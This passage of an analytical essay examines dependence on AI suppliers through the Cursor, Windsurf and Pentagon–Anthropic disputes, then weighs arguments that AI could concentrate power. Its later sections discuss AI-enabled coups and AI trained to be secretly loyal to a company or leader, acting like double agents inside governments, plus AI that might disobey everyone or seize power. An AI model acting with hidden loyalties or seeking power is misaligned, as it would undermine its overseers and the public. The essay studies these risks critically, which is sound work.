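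Menlo is one of Anthropic's largest investors, and its report ranked Anthropic first. Menlo benefits if Anthropic appears to lead, so the ranking deserves more suspicion than the total. The survey may also undercount firms that run open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on their own computers, since those firms don't pay for access.

| Supplier | Share in 2023 | Share in 2025 |
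|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |
| All others | 31% | 12% |

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding the results. The three leaders alone contributed 2,770 points in 2025 (40² + 27² + 21²), and American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. In 2023 the same three companies contributed nearly as much, 2,693 points, although a different company was far ahead. The index measures how suppliers divide sales, not how much customers depend on them. If three suppliers sell nearly interchangeable models, each customer can easily leave any one of them.

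When Menlo asked a smaller group of technical managers in mid-2025, only 11 per cent had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the supplier they already had. This is compatible with Anthropic's rapid rise, because suppliers' shares can change in a growing market even if no customers leave. Suppose 100 firms buy access to models and 50 of them use one supplier. A year later 200 firms are buying, every old customer has stayed, and 10 of the newcomers have chosen that supplier. Its share has fallen from 50 per cent to 30.

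Firms have practical reasons to stay with their AI supplier. They may have spent months adjusting their instructions to one model, testing its answers and getting approval from their security staff. Even if a rival's model becomes better, switching to it would mean redoing much of this work.

### How far behind the alternatives are

The lead in AI has changed hands quickly. Between 18 November and 11 December 2025, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new flagship model, and each could claim first place on some well-known tests. A customer who lost access to one company's model that month could have switched to another of similar quality.

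Open-weight models protect customers from all three companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of about three months. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, which include many of the leading open-weight ones, had trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023. These estimates come from standard tests, and a model that does well on them may still be less reliable in daily work.

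A lag of three to seven months matters very little to an insurer that uses AI to summarise claims, because a model that old could do the job, but it could matter a lot to a bank whose attackers have the newest model.

A developer cannot take back an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Like the rival system in the worked example, the model protects even customers who never use it, because they could switch to it. But somebody still has to supply the chips to run it, and the developer can stop publishing new versions. An American defence contractor may also be unable to use a Chinese model, however good it is.

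### OpenAI and Cursor

Developers use the program Cursor to write software with AI models from several companies. SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor in June 2026 for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with models.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says OpenAI is withdrawing its models from Cursor because it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, it had broken a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that his company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, xAI had used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own. OpenAI's contract let it cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed owners. It set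 the cut-off for 12 November, the longest notice the contract allowed, and said Cursor would get no future models, including Astra.

Cursor could manage without OpenAI. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, put OpenAI's share at about 5 per cent, which Engadget describes as a share of customers and other reports describe as a share of traffic. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) reports that Cursor also already offered Grok 4.5, which it had released with SpaceX's AI division in July.

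Developers could also have opened their own accounts with OpenAI and kept using its existing models inside Cursor. Suppose one in five of the customers who relied on OpenAI had left Cursor instead of doing that or switching models. At Truell's figure, Cursor would have lost 1 per cent of its customers.

OpenAI's threat was credible because OpenAI had a reason to carry it out. IDC (2026), a market research firm, observed that withdrawing the models from Cursor, a leading competitor, would strengthen OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex. But the threat was weak because Cursor had so little to lose.

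On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor as Grok Build. The tool now offers all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that OpenAI got stronger protections over how SpaceX may use its models and their output. Neither company published the financial terms.

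Those protections addressed the complaint OpenAI had made in August, so its threat may have helped to secure them. But OpenAI also dropped the cut-off and supplied the model it had said it would withhold. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats unconfirmed guesses from the technology site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX wanted OpenAI as a customer for its data centres. Anthropic reportedly already pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing. If so, Anthropic, which offered Cursor more of its models, depends on Cursor's owner.

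European law offers customers little protection if a supplier stops serving them. Since September 2025, cloud customers in the European Union have been able to change providers on two months' notice and take their data with them, and from January 2027 the old provider cannot charge for the move. But the rules don't require a provider to keep supplying a customer. The Next Web points out that they cover customers who want to leave, and nobody has ruled on whether they apply to AI models.

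### Windsurf in 2025

Anthropic had treated another coding tool, Windsurf, more harshly. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf for around $3 billion, Anthropic cut off most of the tool's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said the company was short of computing power and preferred to save it for lasting customers.

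Windsurf was more exposed than Cursor because many developers then preferred Claude for coding, and Windsurf had only days to find replacements. It bought some access to Claude from other companies that hosted the model, but not enough, and offered a discount on Google's Gemini. OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf fell through in July for other reasons. Another start-up, Cognition, then bought Windsurf, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access to Claude.

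| | Windsurf, 2025 | Cursor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Feared owner | OpenAI | SpaceX |
| Notice | Less than five days | About eleven weeks |
| Importance of the supplier's models | Many users' first choice | About 5 per cent of use |
| Result | Lost most direct access for about six weeks | Never lost access |

In both cases the supplier objected to the customer's new or likely owner. If a start-up relies on one AI supplier, that supplier may therefore be able to influence who buys the start-up. A buyer that competes with the supplier would have to expect the supplier to cut off the start-up, and so would offer less for it.

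### Models for selected users

A supplier can also refuse access before anyone depends on a model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and offered it only to organisations it had selected. The programme was called Project Glasswing, and its first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. About 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic said defenders needed time to fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

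OpenAI did something similar with Astra in September. The widely sold version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI chose a small group of testers to use the full cyber functions.

AI suppliers have publicly refused some customers. In August OpenAI said Cursor would not get Astra, then reversed the decision. Since September 2025 Anthropic has excluded any company that is more than half owned by firms from China or other countries it does not serve, wherever that company operates. It is less clear whether any government asked for Mythos or for Astra's full cyber functions and was refused. A government would be embarrassed to announce that a company had refused it, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there were none.

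A bank without access to Mythos can't use it to look for flaws in its own systems, so it has to wait for others to find and fix them. It might accept quite demanding terms to join the programme. But it still benefits when a partner fixes software that both use, and its disadvantage would shrink as other developers released similar models.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and sets out the facts that neither side disputed. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

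Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, among other things. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person making the decision. These prohibitions were only promises in a contract, since Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and could not alter or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems.

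In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon insisted on terms that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers and none of them would ever have a veto over it.

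Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally uses for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Using the Act would have meant treating Claude as essential, even though the first threat implied it was too dangerous to use.

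Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth also said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon.

The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two different laws. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the negotiations, wrote to Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

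| Government body | What it did | When |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked Claude | 27 February |
| General Services Administration | Suspended Anthropic's models on an AI platform for federal agencies | 27 February |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Suspended access | 3 March |
| Treasury | Removed Anthropic's models | Within a week |
| Pentagon | Ordered removal within 180 days | 5 March, with a deadline around 1 September |

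The civilian agencies' quick exits suggest that few of their essential tasks relied on Claude. The agencies may not have known this beforehand, since the health department was still telling staff on 2 March to work out where they depended on Claude and what could replace it. The Pentagon needed much longer. According to a CNBC report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

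### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California over one designation and in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, over the other. The California judge, Rita Lin, blocked the measures before her on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court thought a financial risk to one company mattered less than keeping judges out of the military's choice of AI during a war.

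Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, and a D.C. Circuit panel ruled against it 2–1 on 25 September. This table's account of the second ruling comes from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), which is critical of the ruling.

| Question | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What must the government fear? | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation of the system, with or without malice |
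| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | Not after the Pentagon had installed it | Yes, because it trains the model and could in theory supply updates |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because the contract negotiations had failed |
| Should Anthropic have had a hearing first? | Yes | No, because the matter was urgent |

The wording of the two laws explains why the courts answered the first question differently, but not why they disagreed about the government's motive, since they were looking at the same events. The email of 4 March and the government's later talks with Anthropic about Mythos are hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Anthropic gave government partners access to the model in the spring, and news reports cited by Lin said the National Security Agency and NASA had started to use it.

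Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in the D.C. Circuit, arguing that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk. The other two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, had stressed at the May hearing that AI models are unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". In California, however, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model.

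Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, some government contractors may have to report where they use Claude and stop using it for government work if the Pentagon tells them to.

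### The best case for each side

The government's best argument is that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses of something essential. Michael said in a sworn statement that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to their limits. An officer who needed one during an attack would have been in the same position as the Ukrainian officials who asked Musk for Starlink coverage near Crimea.

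Michael made the broader complaint on CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. This does not match the record in California, where Anthropic insisted only on the two limits on surveillance and autonomous killing.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. The Pentagon had worked under limits on both uses for about two years, praised the product and given the company a top secret security clearance. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motives.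 In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, also warns of uncertainty for contractors.

The government's argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, which Lin said it was free to do. It is a much weaker reason to bar defence contractors from using Claude in non-military work, as Hegseth's announcement did.

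### Who had power over whom

Anthropic had less control over the Pentagon than SpaceX had over Ukraine's army, because it could not switch off a model it had already handed over. It could only set terms, withhold newer models and decide how to train them. A supplier could train a model to lean towards the supplier's views. The D.C. Circuit counted this possibility against Anthropic without finding that it had happened.

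The Pentagon had more ways to hurt Anthropic than cancelling its contract. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, but Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it "multiple billions" in revenue in 2026, at least 20 times as much. Most of that harm would have come through other companies that needed the government's business. More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about the measures. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

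By Dahl's measure, neither side had much power over the other on the disputed point, because Anthropic kept its limits and the Pentagon did not accept them. Investors valued Anthropic at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November. The next day, Michael repeated that the company was definitely a supply chain risk. The share price was falling that morning, but the fall had begun before he spoke.

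The Pentagon could reject Anthropic's limits because other suppliers were willing to replace it. OpenAI said its agreement had a safety layer, which Amodei dismissed in a message to his staff as "safety theater". If OpenAI and Google had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use a weaker model or try to compel one of the companies. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in a personal capacity to support Anthropic, but both companies kept selling to the government.

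## How AI capability could become political or economic power

The Pentagon could turn down Anthropic's terms because other companies sold similar models and people still did most of the Pentagon's work. Some researchers expect both to change. If one company's models were far better than the rest, or if AI could replace soldiers, officials and workers, whoever controlled that AI might have much more power than any AI supplier has today.

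Better AI would not automatically give anyone such power. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes the power to do many things from power over other people in Dahl's sense. He writes about AI systems that might seize power, but the distinction also applies to people who control AI. A company whose model invents a drug can do something new, but nobody has to obey the company. There are three arguments for how greater abilities could give a few people control over everyone else.

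### Rulers who need fewer people

No ruler can run a country alone. One argument for worrying about AI starts from this fact:

1. Rulers have needed many people to fight for them, run the government and produce the income it taxes.
2. Ordinary people have political influence largely because they can refuse to do these things.
3. AI could do enough of this work that a refusal would no longer matter.
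4. The AI systems would obey whoever controlled them.
5. Laws and elections would not protect people who could no longer refuse.

Rulers have needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly, and enough members got inside to vote against the decree, which lasted about six hours. The head of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the members out and that he had not complied, though Yoon denied giving the order.

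The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) how the threat of refusal could produce democracy. In their model, a rich elite rules a poorer majority that can occasionally threaten a revolution. The elite can promise to share its wealth, but the majority has little reason to believe the promise, because the elite can break it once the danger has passed. Giving the majority the vote makes the promise credible, because the majority can then set taxes in later years. The elite prefers this only if repression would leave it worse off.

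Suppose democracy would cost the elite $30 billion a year in taxes, while repression would cost $50 billion in soldiers' pay and lost production. The elite would then be better off conceding the vote. If AI reduced the cost of repression to $10 billion, the elite would be better off refusing. An elite that had already conceded the vote would also have more reason to take it back, because a coup would probably be cheaper too.

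Economists disagree about how often countries became democratic because people could refuse to cooperate. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found in *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014) that European countries between 1820 and 1938 were more likely to extend the vote after revolutions elsewhere in Europe. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004) that much of Britain's elite wanted more voters anyway, because politicians would then spend more on public services such as sanitation and less on favours. The ability to refuse probably helped many people get the vote, but it doesn't explain every case.

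Oil states offer a rough test of what happens when a government no longer depends on taxing its people. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied a much longer period in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no such effect when they compared each country with its own past. Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. The leading American AI companies are also in an old democracy, so Norway may be a better guide than Saudi Arabia. The comparison is limited, though, because Norway still needed its people for nearly everything other than funding the government.

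Dario Amodei applies this reasoning to AI in his January 2026 essay. He argues that democracy rests partly on the economy's need for the whole population, and that the democratic bargain may stop working if people lose that leverage. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that this could happen without anyone planning it. A company might replace its staff with AI because its competitors did, and a government might replace its officials to save money. Each decision could be sensible, but together they would leave institutions with less reason to serve people and fewer people in a position to object.

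A small group could also deliberately use AI to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed helpers, and that AI could replace them. They worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader or secretly loyal to someone, and about a few people having exclusive access to the most capable models.

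This requires AI that can do the helpers' work, and today's models cannot patrol a street. It is very uncertain when AI could do all human work. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would be able to do every human task by 2047. When asked about every human occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116. A 69-year difference between the answers to such similar questions is a good reason not to rely on either.

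A coup might need far less than full automation. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to take over a country when other forces chose not to intervene. It acknowledges that coups almost never happen in mature democracies and that armies will hopefully be careful with autonomous systems, but argues that a war or an arms race could lead them to deploy such systems in a hurry.

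The argument is weaker where it assumes that AI will obey whoever controls it. Developers could train military AI to refuse illegal orders, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend, and a system that reliably did so might be a better safeguard than a conscript who is afraid to refuse. But someone who wants to give illegal orders may also be able to decide how developers train the system. AI might also disobey everyone, which could be disastrous but would not give power to the person trying to control it.

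Most retired people neither work nor fight, but democratic governments protect their pensions because they vote in large numbers. They seem to be a counterexample to the claim that voters need something they can withhold, such as labour or military service. But their votes count only because officials, police and soldiers accept election results. If AI systems did those jobs, pensioners would depend on the people who controlled the systems to accept the results.

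### A company that governments cannot match

AI could also give power to a company that has no army and has never won an election. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, sets out how this might happen. Her argument has roughly these premises:

1. Governments will need AI to defend themselves against other people's AI.
2. AI will take over AI research, and progress will become much faster.
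3. The leading company's advantage of a few months will then become a gap that neither its rivals nor governments can close.
4. Governments will have to rely on that company's AI, or will be unable to resist it.
5. No government will take control of the company before then.

Cotra does not state the last premise, but her conclusion needs it.

She says defenders need AI just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Her examples are software flaws, financial fraud, propaganda and drones. The evidence is best for software, where developers already use models such as Claude Mythos to find flaws before attackers do. Her claim about propaganda is much more speculative. She imagines AI that can persuade people of virtually anything, but experiments on voters have found small and mostly temporary effects.

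People can depend on AI without depending on any one company for it. Cotra acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, and that ChatGPT and Claude are fairly interchangeable. The best open-weight models are not far behind, so a government that fell out with one supplier today could use another.

She replies that a few months would matter far more if AI research sped up. A common estimate is that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so the same result needs a third of the computing. At that rate, a company three months ahead can do about 1.3 times as much with each chip as its rival. If algorithms became three times as efficient every month, the same lead would let it do 27 times as much. The rival would still be only three months behind, but its AI could be much weaker.

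This example assumes that the rival cannot catch up by copying. In practice, rivals can learn from the leader because researchers change jobs, companies publish some of their methods, and customers can study how a new model behaves. This helps rivals less if the events in the example take only a few months, and hardly at all if the leader keeps its best model to itself.

Cotra thinks a company with a large enough lead in AI could use that lead in two ways. It could train its AI to be loyal to the company and then sell it to the army and police, which would be like having foreign double agents throughout the government. Or it could sell nothing and use the AI to develop weapons that threatened the American armed forces. The government would depend on the company for its defence in the first case, while in the second it would be weaker than the company, as it would be against a stronger foreign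 army.

Some people who run AI companies share part of this worry. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei said on a podcast that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in the industry, which he said had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident".

### How strongly AI speeds up its own development

The dispute over Cotra's argument is largely about how much AI speeds up AI research. Better models help researchers find better algorithms, which lead to still better models. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when this loop would be strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", where progress keeps getting faster even if a company adds no more staff or chips.

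If the product of the three numbers is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one and progress accelerates. If it is below 1, the extra progress gradually runs out unless people or chips are added from outside.

| Part of the loop | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | Growth in algorithmic efficiency for each 1 per cent of growth in research effort | 1 per cent |
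| Help from AI | Extra research effort from a model that scores one point higher on Epoch AI's capability index | About 9 per cent |
| Effect on capability | Points gained on the index when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient | 6.5 |

With the other two numbers fixed, help from AI would have to reach about 15 per cent a point (1 ÷ 6.5) for the product to reach 1. An estimate of 9 per cent gives about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

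The 9 per cent figure is very rough. Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive by the spring of 2026. The paper assumes that AI gave engineers little or no help in February 2025, and the index has risen 16 points since then. A fourfold increase over 16 points works out at 9 per cent a point. The paper considers the engineers' estimate very likely too high, and if they were only twice as productive, the figure would be about 4 per cent.

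But an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. If all of the fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Nobody outside the companies has the data to check this. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding rose a hundredfold in six months. They also cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the amount of code each of its engineers adds per day has risen about eightfold since 2024, though more code is not the same as more discoveries.

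In a July 2026 note for METR, a research group that tests AI models, two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. So the estimate is evidence that Cotra's scenario had not begun by 2026, but only weak evidence about 2028.

Several bottlenecks could stop the loop even if AI became an excellent researcher. It would still need chips to test its ideas, and some new methods help only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms are useless once they have advanced beyond what the available computing power can support. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The easiest improvements may run out as well. METR had six AI models work on a small language model's training program that people had already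 made many times faster. The Decoder reports that AI agents have contributed little to that project so far.

AI could also get better at AI research without becoming equally good at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues expect fast progress mainly in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can quickly check the answer. A company with a huge lead in programming might be able to launch dangerous cyberattacks but still need years to develop and build an aircraft. Even so, the researchers warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could lead to large differences in power.

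### Whether a government would act first

Governments can coerce a company without having better AI. They can send police to its offices, cut off the electricity to its data centres or forbid suppliers from selling it chips. China forced Ant to reorganise, and the Pentagon threatened to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act.

But the Pentagon had other suppliers. In Cotra's scenario the company has no substitute, and a government that shut it down might leave itself open to attack. The quarrel between Trump and Musk is a closer comparison, because the government could not easily replace SpaceX.

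A government therefore risks little by acting while there are still several good suppliers, but it may not yet see a reason to act. A reader of Cotra's essay, writing as Linch, replied that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering a state. Nationalisation would remove the danger from the company, but it would put the most capable AI under a president or party leader who already commanded an army. The argument about rulers who need fewer people would then apply to that leader.

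Cotra considers trying to keep several companies evenly matched, but points out that a closer race would leave them less time to make their models safe. She prefers rules that would make companies sell outsiders any model they use internally and train models to obey the law rather than the company. An independent party would have to check that companies followed both rules. The first rule would reduce a company's advantage, but a government that bought the model would still depend on the company to keep supplying it.

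In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and the main parts of the chip industry across democratic countries. More governments could then withhold something an AI company needed.

### When wealth itself becomes decisive

The economic argument does not require a coup or a secret weapon. A company or country could become so much richer than everyone else that it got its way by ordinary trade:

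1. AI and robots will be able to do most work, so an economy will be able to grow without more workers.
2. One company or country will reach this point first and grow much faster than the rest.
3. It will keep most of the gains.
4. It will be able to get all the energy, materials and land it needs.
5. With most of the world's wealth, it will get its way even with people who refuse its money.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total thinking AI systems can do is growing hundreds of times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years once it can replace human researchers. They also expect industry to expand explosively.

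According to 80,000 Hours, no country has more than a quarter of the world's income and no company has as much as 1 per cent. The table shows how long a country or company starting from these shares would take to reach half of the world's income if the rest of the world grew by 3 per cent a year.

| Annual growth of the leader | Country that starts with 25% | Company that starts with 1% |
|---|---|---|
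| 10% | 17 years | 70 years |
| 20% | 7 years | 30 years |
| 50% | 3 years | 12 years |

China's economy grew by about 10 per cent a year for three decades, close to the fastest any large country has sustained for so long. AI companies have grown much faster, roughly tripling their revenue each year, but they started from almost nothing. A company can triple its sales quickly when its customers spend little on its product, but not once they spend a large part of their income on it.

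There is little sign yet that AI is raising growth this much. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4 per cent over the next three years. They may be poor judges of such a fast-changing technology, but even a gain ten times as large would be far below the rates in the table.

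AI companies may also fail to keep the gains. In another study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, people valued AI chatbots at much more than the companies earned from them. While several suppliers compete, most of the benefit goes to customers through low prices. Competition would hold prices down much less if one company got far ahead, so the economic argument that a company could gain power partly relies on Cotra's argument.

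Factories, mines and power stations take longer to build than software does to copy. The leader would need land and minerals that others owned, and a company would need permission from at least one government. Robots that could build more robots would make labour much less of a constraint, but they would still need land and materials. A large country has an advantage because it already controls territory and has an army to protect it.

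One objection to distinguishing wealth from the power of controlling a system is that extreme wealth would be decisive. Money has failed to buy some kinds of influence because people had alternatives to the buyer's offer and rivals could match the buyer's spending. Musk's opponents matched his in Wisconsin, but nobody could match the spending of someone who owned half of the world's wealth.

If a system's controller refused to sell, such an owner could also build a better system, offer it free for ten years and wait for people to depend on it. It could do the same with medicine, energy and weapons. Wealth would then be quite a good guide to power, and distinguishing the two would have little practical use.

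The distinction between wealth and control over what others depend on would still help explain how the owner gained power. Whoever controlled an economy that produced half of everything could threaten to cut off trade with almost anyone, as Hirschman's large country could threaten a small one. Their wealth would have become power because others depended on that trade. A fortune held as company shares would be less secure, because the owner would need a government to enforce the claim, as Khodorkovsky found when he lost Yukos.

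The challenge is more serious for countries than for companies, and more serious for owners who directly control machines than for investors with a claim on profits. At today's levels of inequality, two equally rich people can still have very different amounts of power.

### What 272 experts estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on how likely such outcomes were. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see how others answered and why, and can then change their answers.

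Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that a risk might cause over the next five years. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments would take no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they would make practical, cost-effective efforts. The table gives the average chance of catastrophic harm for four of the 24 risks.

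| Risk | No new measures | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The 18 per cent covers more than the chance of a coup or of one company overpowering governments. The full name of the risk was "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", and its definition included greater inequality. Catastrophic harm could mean the collapse of democracy around the world, more than a million deaths or financial losses of more than $100 billion, which is less than a seventh of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026. An expert who expected AI to make many workers poorer could therefore have given a high figure without expecting anyone to seize power.

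The experts rated only risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 of them rated each one. People who study a danger may worry about it more than others do, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do. The uncertainty range for power centralisation, from 12.1 to 24.8 per cent, covers only the variation among these experts, not the chance that they are all too worried.

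When the whole panel chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5 per cent included power centralisation, which ranked second after weapons and cyberattacks. This is good evidence that many specialists take the problem seriously. It does not help decide between the three arguments, because the survey had no question about how power would become concentrated.

### Which way the dependence runs

Under Emerson's theory, AI could increase a controller's power by making others need the controller more or by making the controller need them less.

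| Premise | Whose dependence would change | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces soldiers, officials and workers | The controller needs others less | AI does some office work but cannot replace an army |
| AI obeys its controller | The controller needs willing helpers less | Developers can influence what AI does, but not reliably |
| Governments need AI for defence | Others need the controller more | Fairly good for software, speculative elsewhere |
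| Rivals cannot close the gap | Others need the controller more | The leading companies are months apart |
| No government takes over the company | The controller still needs legal permission, power and chips | Governments have often coerced companies |
| The leader produces most of the world's goods | Others need the controller more | No sign of it in economic growth |
| The leader can get all the materials it needs | The controller needs others less | Chips, land and energy still limit growth |

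Competition between AI suppliers limits dependence on any one of them, but it does much less to stop AI from making rulers less dependent on people. If five companies sold equally good models, none could easily dictate terms to a government. The government could still buy replacements for its soldiers and officials from any of them. Citizens could then lose the power that comes from being able to refuse to serve, even if no AI company gained power over the government.

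## Whether shares and dividends would give people a say

If AI replaced most workers and soldiers, people could lose their wages and the power they have from being able to refuse to work or fight. Politicians and AI companies have proposed giving everyone a share of what AI earns, which could make up for the lost wages. This income would make up for the lost power only if people could also decide something that mattered to the companies or the government, and could respond if the payments stopped.

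### Public wealth funds

OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026. According to the passages that Futurism quotes, the fund would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

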